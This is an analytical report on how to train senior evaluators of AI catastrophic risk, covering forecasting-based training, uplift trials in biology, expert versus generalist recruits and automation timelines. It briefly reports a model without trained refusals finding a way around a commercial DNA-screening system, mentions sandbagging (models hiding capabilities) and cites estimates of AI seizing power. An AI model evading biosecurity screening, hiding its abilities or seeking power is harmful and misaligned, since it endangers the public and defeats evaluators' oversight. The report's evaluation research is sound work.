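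A study of nurses by Klein's colleagues offers a model for preparing such cases. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they recognised a sick baby. The researchers questioned them about particular incidents and listed the signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then turned the list into a course for new nurses. Someone could interview experienced evaluators in the same way about the moments when they stopped believing a result.

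Two obstacles are that few old cases have a known answer and that flaws invented by an AI system may not resemble the ones that occur in practice. Beginners may also use the tools badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI models, although a photograph might have helped them find what had gone wrong. A trainee who asks the model for a verdict before judging the case gets no practice.

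Practice on old cases could probably replace much of what junior work taught, but someone would have to pay for it. Employers used to get the training almost free because they needed the junior work done anyway. No single employer has much reason to cover the cost of separate training, and this is a better argument for outside funding than a general shortage of talent.

### Courses, placements and accreditation

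Short courses are the easiest training to buy. BABL AI, which audits AI systems, charged $3,000 for an AI testing bootcamp that began in March 2026 and included a year's access to recordings. Frank Rimerman's five-day *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Training*, held in July 2026, prepared people to audit organisations against an international standard for managing AI. Courses like these can teach procedures that are useful for checking a company's controls. But five days is too short for anyone to find out whether their judgment of a model was right.

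Longer placements come closer to the real job. In a fellowship, a newcomer spends some months on a project under an experienced researcher. In a secondment, an employee of one organisation works temporarily inside another. In a supervised review, the trainee writes a separate opinion on a live case and compares it with the lead reviewer's. If Anthropic agreed, the six METR staff inside the company could in principle take a trainee with them, who would see confidential evidence that no course can offer.

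In all three, most of the feedback comes from a mentor, and mentors disagree, as the safety researchers who scored proposals for TASTE often did. A trainee who learns to match one mentor may also learn that mentor's mistakes, so it would be better to have two mentors who give their views separately.

Placement rates can mislead applicants and funders, because a programme could place everyone in AI safety jobs without producing any senior evaluators. The useful figure is how many former trainees now decide, sign or advise on risk conclusions.

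A certificate could help employers who can't judge candidates for themselves. Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and specialty endorsements. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Narrower schemes already exist. Sensiba, an accounting firm, has provisional accreditation to audit companies against AIUC-1, a private standard for AI products.

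Accreditation might reward whatever is easiest to examine, such as knowledge of the rules. To avoid this, the highest tier could require a record of scored predictions and a test on old cases that contain hidden flaws, while the lowest could require a course and an exam. Without a requirement like this, a top-tier certificate would mostly show that its holder had worked in the field for a long time.

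### A training design that supplies feedback

The survey before the laboratory trial shows how to produce such a record. People committed themselves to numbers before anyone knew the results, so they could not claim afterwards to have expected them. An evaluator could do the same with every evaluation:

1. Before testing starts, the trainee reads the plan and writes down probabilities for about ten outcomes, with a reason for each. Will the model solve more than half the tasks? Will another week of elicitation raise its score by ten points? Will an outside reviewer find a flaw that changes the rating?
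2. A supervisor and an AI model answer the same questions separately, and someone also works out what the current trend would predict. A trainee who cannot beat the trend has not yet shown any skill.
3. Before anyone signs the conclusion, the trainee imagines that it has turned out to be disastrously wrong and spends two minutes writing down why. Klein developed this exercise, the premortem, to bring out doubts that people suppress once an organisation has committed itself to a plan.
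4. When the results arrive, the trainee scores the predictions and explains the worst one to the supervisor.
5. Six and twelve months later, the organisation retests the model with better tools and scores every earlier claim that it could not do something.

The explanations in the fourth step are essential because people can learn from a score that they were wrong, but not which sign they missed. Forecasters in the tournament could see their scores and rankings all year, and those who came back still did no better than newcomers.

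One evaluation a month would give a trainee about 120 scored predictions a year, within the tournament's range of 100 to 150 questions. At least half of the predictions should be about whether tests are valid and about the work of outside reviewers. Otherwise trainees will mainly learn to predict test scores, which a trend line already predicts well.

A funder could test the design fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign half of 60 trainees to record and score their predictions while the other half did the same work without scoring. After a year, it could give everyone the same set of unfamiliar old cases with known answers. Sixty people would be enough to detect a large benefit, though probably not one as small as the 45-minute course produced.

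## Domain experts and machine-learning generalists as candidates

A training programme can admit virologists, chemists and security researchers and teach them how AI evaluations work, or it can admit people who already build or study AI models and teach them enough about weapons or crime to judge the risks. This choice doesn't arise for the automation of AI research, because machine learning is itself the field where the harm would occur. The choice matters most for biological and chemical risks, and most of the evidence comes from biology.

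### What each would get wrong alone

A domain expert has watched real projects fail, so they know which steps are hard in practice. A machine-learning generalist knows how a test score can mislead. The score may be too low because the model refused to answer, had broken tools or got only one attempt, or it may be too high because the questions were in the training data or were much tidier than real work.

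Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would help a novice complete a dangerous five-step laboratory project. Without the model, the novice has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 5% chance of completing the other, so the chance of completing the whole project is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3.3%.

The developer tests the model on each step, and it does very well on the four easy ones but fails the hard one. Even if the model made those four steps certain, the novice's chance of success would rise only to 5%, but a generalist working alone might see only four successes out of five and warn of a serious risk.

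A biologist would see immediately that the hard step is the one to worry about, but might call the model harmless because it failed that step. This could also be a mistake. Perhaps the model declined to answer and the scoring code recorded the refusal as a failure. If better testing showed that the model raises the novice's chance at the hard step from 5% to 30%, the novice's chance of completing the project would be about 20%, six times what it was.

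In June 2026, SecureBio tested an OpenAI model before its release. One task involved the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version with safeguards refused the task outright, while a version without trained refusals found a known way around one commercial screening system in the large majority of attempts. Anyone who tested only the first version would have learned nothing about the model's ability. But SecureBio also judged that the method would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out, a judgment that someone who knew only about AI models could hardly have made.

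Experts can also run checks that nobody else can. In April, three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished follow-up study. The model therefore could not have been repeating a paper, and only someone who knew the work could have recognised the match.

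### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing the model alone as well. If H is the score of people working without the model, A the score of the model alone, and HA the score of people using the model, then

uplift = HA / H

synergy = HA / max(H, A)

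Uplift above 1 means the model helps people, while synergy below 1 means people using the model do worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues say that developers' own uplift studies have often had too few participants or no control group.

The largest effects come from work at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience hard questions and coding tasks. Access to several 2025 models raised their accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. On one virology test they scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, an uplift of 5.4. But on a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3% while the best model alone scored 49.2%, a synergy of about 0.5. A novice who had copied that model's answers would have scored nearly twice as high. Only ten of the 57 participants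 worked on the written questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

The effect nearly disappeared in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial with 153 novices, in which the models did not help more people finish the three core tasks. They did seem to help people get further. Novices with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked and mastered cell culture about six days sooner. The estimated uplift pooled across all tasks was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

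So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore does not show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when an answer was wrong, and the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a third trial, which used expert graders instead of a laboratory. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only the internet, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.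 The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

Only the radiological plans met that standard. After the developer changed the model's training and filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest. But nobody could test the plans by carrying them out, so the result depends on the graders' judgment.

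The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that judgment. Parry and colleagues found that the median virologist expected 30% of the novices without AI to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8%. They had also expected cell culture to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the novices without AI managed it. Cloning and virus production were much harder than they had expected. After ten years in the laboratory, a scientist may no longer remember what beginners find difficult. Experts probably know which steps are hard for trained people, but their estimates for novices need checking against trials.

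Trials that measure how much models help experts would make better use of the experts' knowledge. Anthropic has run some that used written plans rather than laboratory work. In its trial of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable. No published trial appears to have tested experts in the laboratory. METR warns that such trials will be much harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success is hard to define when the research is new. A generalist could not define it alone.

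### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known argument against hiring experts comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

Models have improved only a little since then. SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0% in April 2026, higher than any expert's score on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June. The research group Epoch AI found that most other published multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated sooner.

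A score of 22.1% makes the virologists look worse than they were. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a person gets credit only for picking out every true one. If every question had five statements, someone with a 74% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, would score about 22%. By the same calculation, o3 would judge about 85% of the statements correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol about 88%, so both models did better than the virologists, but by less than the scores suggest.

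The test does show that a company should not hire a virologist to answer troubleshooting questions. It also shows that experts will find it increasingly hard to check a model's answers one by one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on another SecureBio test, which covers facts that only a handful of specialists know, and no human expert has done as well. Graders may be among the first experts to lose work. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could grade plans first and people could then validate the scores.

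A model that beats virologists at virology may not be able to replace them as evaluators. Virologists wrote the questions and already knew the answers, whereas an evaluator has to work out what a high score means for someone doing laboratory work. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test was one of the abilities that led the median expert to raise the estimated risk of an epidemic. Yet access to o3 did not help more of the novices in the laboratory finish.

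### Whom employers hire

AI companies advertise for people with knowledge of particular weapons. Ascott (2026), in *What Can The Disaster-Focused Roles AI Companies Are Hiring For Tell Us*, reported in May that Anthropic was looking for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives" and OpenAI for a "Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks". These titles show that the companies want this knowledge on staff and not only from consultants, but they don't show who was hired or whether those people make any decisions. A policy manager who sets the rules for what a model may explain about explosives probably makes judgments about acceptable risk, while a researcher may mostly produce test results.

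The 2026 planning trial specified in more detail who counted as an expert. Its technical graders needed an advanced or completed PhD in the relevant science, knowledge of the weapons themselves, or decades of work in a nuclear reactor setting. A separate group of operational graders, who judged whether an attacker would be caught, qualified through research on terrorism or organised crime, or through long experience in the military, intelligence or law enforcement. A training programme that recruits only scientists as domain experts would miss candidates with these operational backgrounds.

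METR's staff are the best example of the generalist route, but people disagree about their backgrounds. In an online discussion, Beth Barnes estimated that only two or three of METR's employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety just before they joined. Another participant listed 14 employees who had been in or around AI safety for years. Barnes agreed that a few of them had been doing such work, but said that others had been students, grantmakers or policy staff.

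Barnes and the critic were mostly asking different questions. Barnes wanted to know whether METR had taken people away from other technical safety work, and it seems to have taken few. The critic wanted to know whether METR draws on a community of people who already cared about the problem, and it clearly does. Candidates don't need a previous job in AI safety, but earlier research projects or contacts in the field seem to help a great deal.

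The generalist route can also be much faster than becoming an authority on a subject such as virology. METR hired Nikola Jurkovic, who contributed to its October review of Anthropic's case on misaligned models, straight from an undergraduate degree with some student research on AI safety.

Some of the scarcest people are neither domain experts nor machine-learning generalists. One of the organisers of the laboratory trial wrote for METR that the main obstacle to running more trials is a lack of talent, "especially excellent ops", rather than money. Someone had to find 153 volunteers, get ethical approval and keep a laboratory running for eight weeks. An experienced clinical trial manager might contribute more to such a project than another virologist or programmer.

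### Which knowledge keeps its value

The most encouraging evidence for domain experts comes from a study of programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who had never written code could be rated an expert if the task was accounting.

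Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, meaning that Claude judged the session successful and found hard evidence such as a passed test. Users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When something went wrong, novices gave up in 19% of sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A background in software mattered much less, as people in software jobs succeeded in 30% of their sessions and people in other occupations in 26%.

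If this carried over to risk evaluation, it would favour virologists over programmers, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. Unlike conclusions about catastrophic risk, coding sessions often end with a test that passes or fails. The ratings may also be partly circular, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of the same type and value, but that would not remove this problem.

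The division of labour is the part most likely to carry over to risk evaluation. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, including what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Choosing a threat model and setting a threshold are decisions about what to do, and they depend on understanding the harm.

Even taken at face value, the study gives little support for deep specialisation, because most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate and becoming an expert added little. In Anthropic's crop-defense exercise, most of the generalist biologists beat the specialists, though there were only six teams. Both results suggest that an evaluator competent in two fields may be more useful than one who has mastered a single field.

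Automation threatens machine-learning generalists more than domain experts at first. Much of their paid work today is building and running tests, and AI systems already do a lot of that. Developers also have strong reasons to automate AI research before virology, because they have plenty of their own data and quick feedback to train on. The best models already choose machine-learning experiments more efficiently than human experts do. Knowing how a test can give misleading results should stay valuable for longer, so generalists who have only engineering skills are in a much weaker position than those who also have this knowledge. METR rejected every evaluation that models designed, which suggests that AI has not learned this yet.

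Experts have lost their advantage over AI systems in recalling facts, but they still have a better sense of what matters in a real project, at least for now. SecureBio's scientists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave meaningful help even to experts, but that people were still necessary because of its "limitations in judgement and perspective". SecureBio has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells that kind of judgment, but the finding is consistent with AI systems' weak results on open-ended laboratory decisions.

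An expert's value is also tied to one threat. In the planning trial, the radiological results warranted action and the biological ones did not, but a virologist could not have helped with the radiological work. Chemistry and biology each needed their own 12 technical graders. Only the radiological and nuclear plans could share most of theirs, because the same knowledge applies to both. The 32 operational graders, by contrast, worked across all four fields, because knowledge of how attackers get caught applies to many weapons. A machine-learning generalist can work across an even wider range of areas, from biology to hacking to the automation of research.

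Domain experts' work can change even while the threat remains. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having passed the threshold for known biological weapons, so it has less need for a virologist to judge whether the next model passes it. It still needs someone to decide what the model should refuse to explain. SecureBio tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol with questions that experts had written and sorted into dangerous and harmless groups. The model refused 66% of the dangerous questions, while the best systems refuse more than 90%, and it answered 99% of the harmless ones. Sorting these questions takes a biologist, and which group a question belongs in can change as the science changes.

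If senior evaluation roles disappear, the virologist probably has a better fallback than the generalist. Hospitals, vaccine companies and public health agencies will still employ virologists, though someone who has been away from the laboratory for five years would return with stale skills. Doing evaluation work part-time would reduce that risk and keep the expert's knowledge current. The generalist's obvious fallback is a technical job at an AI company, but the same automation that ended the evaluation role may have reached that job too.

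### Which route suits which role

| Role | Better starting point | What the person still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Head of risk at a developer, covering every threat | Generalist | Enough of each field to notice when a specialist's answer is weak |
| Reviewer of claims about automated research or misaligned models | Generalist | How to judge a whole argument and not only its tests |
| Reviewer of biological or chemical risk | Domain expert | How refusals, tools and repeated attempts change a score |
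| Government adviser on a single threat | Domain expert | The same, and how to explain uncertainty to a minister |
| Designer of uplift trials | Mixed team | How to run a large experiment on people |

Computer security falls between the two routes. A security researcher is a domain expert, but usually writes code and can quickly learn how models work. An attack on a replica network either succeeds or fails, which gives fast feedback both to experts and to the AI systems that may replace them.

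For biological and chemical risks, the quickest way to get someone competent in both fields is to train a domain expert in AI evaluation. An experienced virologist can probably learn how AI tests go wrong in a placement of several months, whereas a doctorate in virology takes years. The coding study suggests that a working knowledge of biology would give machine-learning researchers most of the benefit of a biology degree, so a programme for generalists could aim for that, perhaps with some weeks in a laboratory watching experiments fail.

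Most hard cases will still need more than one person, and how they work together affects the result. If the generalist presents the scores first, the biologist may simply react to them. It would be better if each wrote down a conclusion before seeing the other's. In the planning trial, technical and operational graders scored separately, and another grader stepped in when two scores differed by at least three points on the 11-point scale.

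To score a plan's chance of success, Gupta and colleagues used the lower of the two panels' averages. If the scientists gave a plan a 60% chance and the operational experts gave it 10%, the plan counted as 10%. That makes sense for an attack, which fails if any essential part fails. The same rule would be dangerous when a generalist and a biologist disagree about whether a test was sound, because the lower estimate might come from the person who had not noticed that the model was refusing to answer. The person in the senior role, whatever their first degree, has to understand both arguments well enough to decide which one is mistaken.

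## How long the jobs must last to repay the training

An experienced virologist might learn to evaluate AI systems in a placement of about six months, while a student who begins with a doctorate needs around five years. Whether either route is worthwhile depends on the useful window, the time between when a person becomes able to hold a role and when a human in that role no longer adds anything.

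The useful window can end before the job does. Suppose an evaluator qualifies in 2028 and signs risk reports until 2038, but from 2031 AI systems find every problem the evaluator would have found. The useful window is then three years of a ten-year job. If the employer instead abolishes the post in 2030, the window is two years, even if a human would still have caught mistakes that the AI systems missed.

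### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

Forecasters mostly predict when AI will automate AI research, or all work, rather than risk evaluation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. By this they mean that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

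Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's recent assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also extended several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it seems, because several of them depend on evidence from one company.

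Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep finding better ways to use a fixed amount of computing power, with each improvement making the next easier, until they made ten years of progress in about six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

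Other forecasts fall in between. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The track record of recent forecasts is a reason to take the early dates seriously. When Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Events they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Stretching Clark's forecast by the same factor would give a date between the end of 2028 and early 2034, though Todd's finding comes from short-range predictions and may not apply to longer ones.

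The early forecasts are also unstable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. Less than three months later they changed them sharply, because even their most aggressive August model had given less than a 4% chance of as much AI-driven acceleration as they now think has happened. Someone who chose a two-year course in August because of those forecasts would have had to reconsider within three months.

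### Whether evaluators would outlast researchers

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI research to be automated early, for a reason that suggests evaluation will be automated later. Patel points out that AI companies care mainly about whether a new method makes training more efficient or models smarter, which an experiment can show. AI could therefore take over most of the research without learning to ask deep questions. Nobody can run an equivalent experiment to check a judgment about catastrophic risk, and AI systems have done worst at judgments of that kind. But if Patel is right that automated research would soon produce AI as good as the best experts in every field, evaluation jobs might outlast research jobs by only a year or two.

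Demand for checking may also rise as research speeds up. Anthropic expects that if AI systems begin to build their own successors, people will shift most of their effort to oversight, validation and verification. The company already finds that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Companies short of reviewers may hire more, but they may also automate reviewing. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

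Institutions may also be slow to change. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk on how society absorbs AI, argues that the deepest changes to how people organise work take decades and have not really started, even in software. Slow change and rules that require a human could preserve evaluation jobs for a long time, but they are less likely to keep those jobs useful. Many evaluators also work in or alongside the companies that adopt AI fastest.

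The window could also close before AI has fully automated research. The AI Futures Project's milestone compares AI with the best researchers in the world, but an evaluator of ordinary ability stops adding anything once AI is better than them. Progress could also become too fast for human review. If ten years of progress took six months, the field would advance by nearly three years' worth during a seven-week review like METR's in the spring, and the company might replace the model several times before the reviewer finished.

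### A model of the useful years

A simple calculation shows how much the length of training matters. Suppose the risk that the window closes is the same every year, at a constant rate h. If training takes T years and the career after it could last up to L years, then

expected useful years = e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

The first factor, e^(−hT), is the chance that the role is still useful when training ends. The rest of the formula is the average number of useful years after that, for someone who would otherwise retire after L years. The value of h is 0.693 divided by the forecast's median, the number of years from now by which the role has a 50% chance of having ended.

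For example, if the median is two years, h is about 0.35. Someone who trains for three years has a 35% chance of finishing in time, and those who finish in time can expect about 2.9 useful years, so the average for everyone who starts training is 1.0 years. The table assumes a career of up to 30 years. Its medians roughly match forecasts from the AI Futures Project (one year), Clark (two years) and Erdil (14 years), assuming evaluation ends when the milestones they forecast arrive.

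| Training time | Median of 1 year | Median of 2 years | Median of 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.0 useful years | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| One year | 0.7 | 2.0 | 14.9 |
| Three years | 0.2 | 1.0 | 13.5 |
| Five years | 0.05 | 0.5 | 12.2 |

Each extra year of training removes half the expected useful years if the median is one year, 29% if it is two, and 5% if it is 14. Speed of entry therefore matters much more on short timelines than on long ones. Training for three years instead of one can still be worthwhile, but at a median of one year it would have to make the person four times as useful in each year of work. At a median of two years they would have to be twice as useful, and at 14 years about 10% more useful.

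The formula also gives the minimum time the jobs must last. For someone to expect at least one useful year per year of training, the median must be about 1.2 times the training time. That is a little over a year for a one-year course, nearly four years for a three-year course and about six years for a doctorate. To expect three useful years per year of training, they need a median of 2.7 years for the one-year course and almost nine years for the three-year course.

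People disagree most about the doctorate. Phillip Isola, who supervises doctoral students at MIT, defends it in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), arguing that human expertise will matter for a long time and that becoming an expert will take about as many hours as it always has, because the limit is the human brain. Isola also warns that change may take ten times as long as people expect. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, argued nearly the opposite in a June 2026 talk at Stanford. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026) reports the argument that if AI reaches human level within three years, the usual path from doctorate to tenure is no longer a safe plan, since a single prompt to a new model might soon surpass two years of work.

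The table supports either position, depending on the median assumed. If Isola is right that nobody can shorten the hours, people who believe in a short window should look for candidates who have already done them rather than for a faster doctorate.

Someone who gives each of the three medians a one-third chance would expect 5.9 useful years after one year of training and 4.9 after three. The loss is modest because most of the expected years come from the long forecast, in which a late start makes little difference. So if every useful year counted equally, even someone who took the short forecasts seriously could justify a fairly long training.

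### If the last years matter most

Some useful years will probably matter more than others. The decisions with the highest stakes may come just before AI can do everything, when companies decide whether to let it build its successors. With the same equal weights, a person who trains for one year has a 65% chance of being in the role when the window closes, compared with 38% for a person who trains for three. By this measure, the advantage of the shorter course grows from about 20% to 70%.

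That probably overstates the case for speed, because the human's contribution shrinks toward the end of the window even as the stakes rise. The most valuable year may come somewhat earlier. But the short forecasts deserve extra weight for another reason. If the roles last until 2040, funders can still train people for them in 2030, whereas if the decisive year is 2027, only people who are ready soon can help.

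*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) takes this reasoning furthest. Jurkovic, who works at METR, thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 if nobody intervenes, and favours work that produces results within six to 12 months. For technical people not employed by AI companies, that includes working inside a developer to investigate incidents and models' hidden abilities. Almost nobody starting from scratch could become good at this in time.

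### People already partway through

The formula should count only the training time that remains, because time already spent can't be recovered. With a forecast median of two years, someone with one year left of a three-year programme can expect 2.0 useful years for one more year of effort. A beginner on the same programme can expect 1.0 useful year for three years of effort, about a sixth as much per year of training. The same forecast can therefore be a good reason not to start the programme without being a good reason to quit near the end.

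News can change that calculation, as it did between August and November, so a programme that provides something useful after each stage is safer than one that is useful only once completed. The table also leaves out anything a trainee contributes before finishing, which understates the value of placements, where a newcomer may notice a real mistake in the first month. Isola similarly argues that doctoral research may help bring about the next year's progress even if AI then overtakes it.

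The long forecasts need correcting downward, because jobs also end for reasons other than automation, as the American testing centre's staff found when an executive order left them out. If such events ended jobs at a rate of 0.1 a year, on top of Erdil's median forecast for automation, the expected useful years from one year of training would fall from 14.9 to 5.7. That estimate is too pessimistic for someone who can move to another evaluator, but a programme that prepares people for a single agency should allow for it.

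### What a slowdown would change

The shortest forecasts all assume that development continues at full speed. Paul Christiano, who previously led AI safety at the American testing centre and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that within a year AI will be able to overthrow the government if nothing slows its development. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

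A slowdown could greatly lengthen the window. These figures assume a median of two years without one:

| | One year of training | Three years of training |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2.0 useful years | 1.0 |
| Two-year pause, starting now | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Risk of the window closing halved for good | 4.8 | 3.4 |

A slowdown would help long courses the most in proportion, because it would keep more of their students from finishing too late. But the likelihood of a slowdown matters as much as its effect. With a one-in-four chance of a two-year pause, three years of training would yield an average of 1.3 useful years instead of 1.0, which is still a poor return.

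Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That would require an agreement among companies in several countries, and compliance would be hard to verify because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The parties would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Those decisions require people who can judge what a model is able to do, so a negotiated pause would probably create senior evaluation roles as well as prolong them. It would need many of these people at the start, before anyone who began training when the talks opened was ready.

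## How this investment compares with other uses of people and money

Training someone for a senior evaluation role can be a poor investment even if the role lasts long enough to make up for the time and money spent on training, because the same years or dollars might have done more elsewhere. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative someone gives up. It may be very high for an established vaccine researcher and close to zero for a graduate with no job offer.

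Plans also differ in option value, the benefit of being able to change course after learning more. Suppose there is an even chance that human evaluators will be useful for a long time, and nobody will know for a year whether they will. Long training for a senior role is worth 10 if they are and nothing if they aren't, while a technical safety job is worth 4 either way. Starting the training now is therefore worth 5 on average. Someone could also take the technical job for a year and then decide. If starting the training late reduces its value by 1, this plan is worth 9 if evaluators remain useful and 4 if they don't, an average of 6.5. Being able to wait is therefore worth 1.5 more than the best fixed plan. It is worth much less if the most important decisions are made within that year.

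### Four alternatives

Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of safety frameworks and now works at Anthropic, used to expect little from it. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, he wants to "shovel people into it, shovel money into it". Researchers can now train a model to misbehave, try a remedy and see whether it works. Quick feedback also helps AI learn a task, however, so alignment research may pay off sooner than evaluation training but stop needing people earlier. (Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic, because his wife is its president and a co-founder.)

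Policy work affects whether evaluation posts exist and whether companies have to listen to the people in them. Opinions of its value have changed with the political climate. Karnofsky's *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, published on Cold Takes in early 2023, warns that government work probably takes a long time to have an impact. In 2025 he thought people were investing slightly too much in federal policy, given how unwelcoming Washington was. *Policy career planning*, from August 2026, describes policymakers considering ideas that they would have laughed at four months earlier. It also gives a first-hand account of many newcomers becoming a top expert in some niche within 12 months, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

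Another option is to build automated evaluation tools. A program that searches test logs for cheating can help every evaluator at once, and its builder needn't wait for a senior post to open. Making execution work cheaper also tends to raise demand for senior judgment, until the tools start to replace that judgment too. The main weakness is that AI companies may build the tools anyway, since they need many of the same ones and can outbid a nonprofit for engineers. An outsider probably adds most by building tools that companies have less reason to publish, such as tests of whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is.

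The closest alternative to a training programme is learning on the job in an evaluation role, and it is often the better choice. The employer pays, the work is useful from the first month, and the newcomer may see evidence that no course can offer. However, most vacancies are for execution work, and experience alone doesn't reliably improve judgment, so the newcomer would have to record predictions and score them. A separate programme is worthwhile only if it provides feedback that the job lacks, or prepares people who couldn't yet get an evaluation job.

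### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, announced in April 2025 that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) describes this as "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the organisation and scored the AI forecasts discussed earlier, explained the new advice in an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2026. In February, several people whom Todd considered among the best AI forecasters had put the chance that AI would automate AI research that year at about 10%. This shocked Todd, who nevertheless does not tell everyone to plan for the shortest timeline. Todd considers three scenarios: an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, one in the early 2030s, and a plateau that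 could last decades. Todd advises established people to concentrate on the first, but thinks younger people should usually plan for something slower because they will be able to help more later.

Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government position can help perhaps 10 to 100 times as much as a new graduate. Whether those years are worthwhile depends on how fast the chance of reaching the position in time falls. Tenfold growth over ten years is a continuous rate of ln(10)/10, or 0.23 a year. In the earlier model of useful years, that growth outpaces the risk of the role ending only if the median forecast is more than three years away. For hundredfold growth, the median forecast need only be more than 18 months away.

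This calculation overstates the value of long careers, because many people who set out to reach an influential position never do. If one in ten succeeds and the rest gain nothing, the tenfold advantage disappears.

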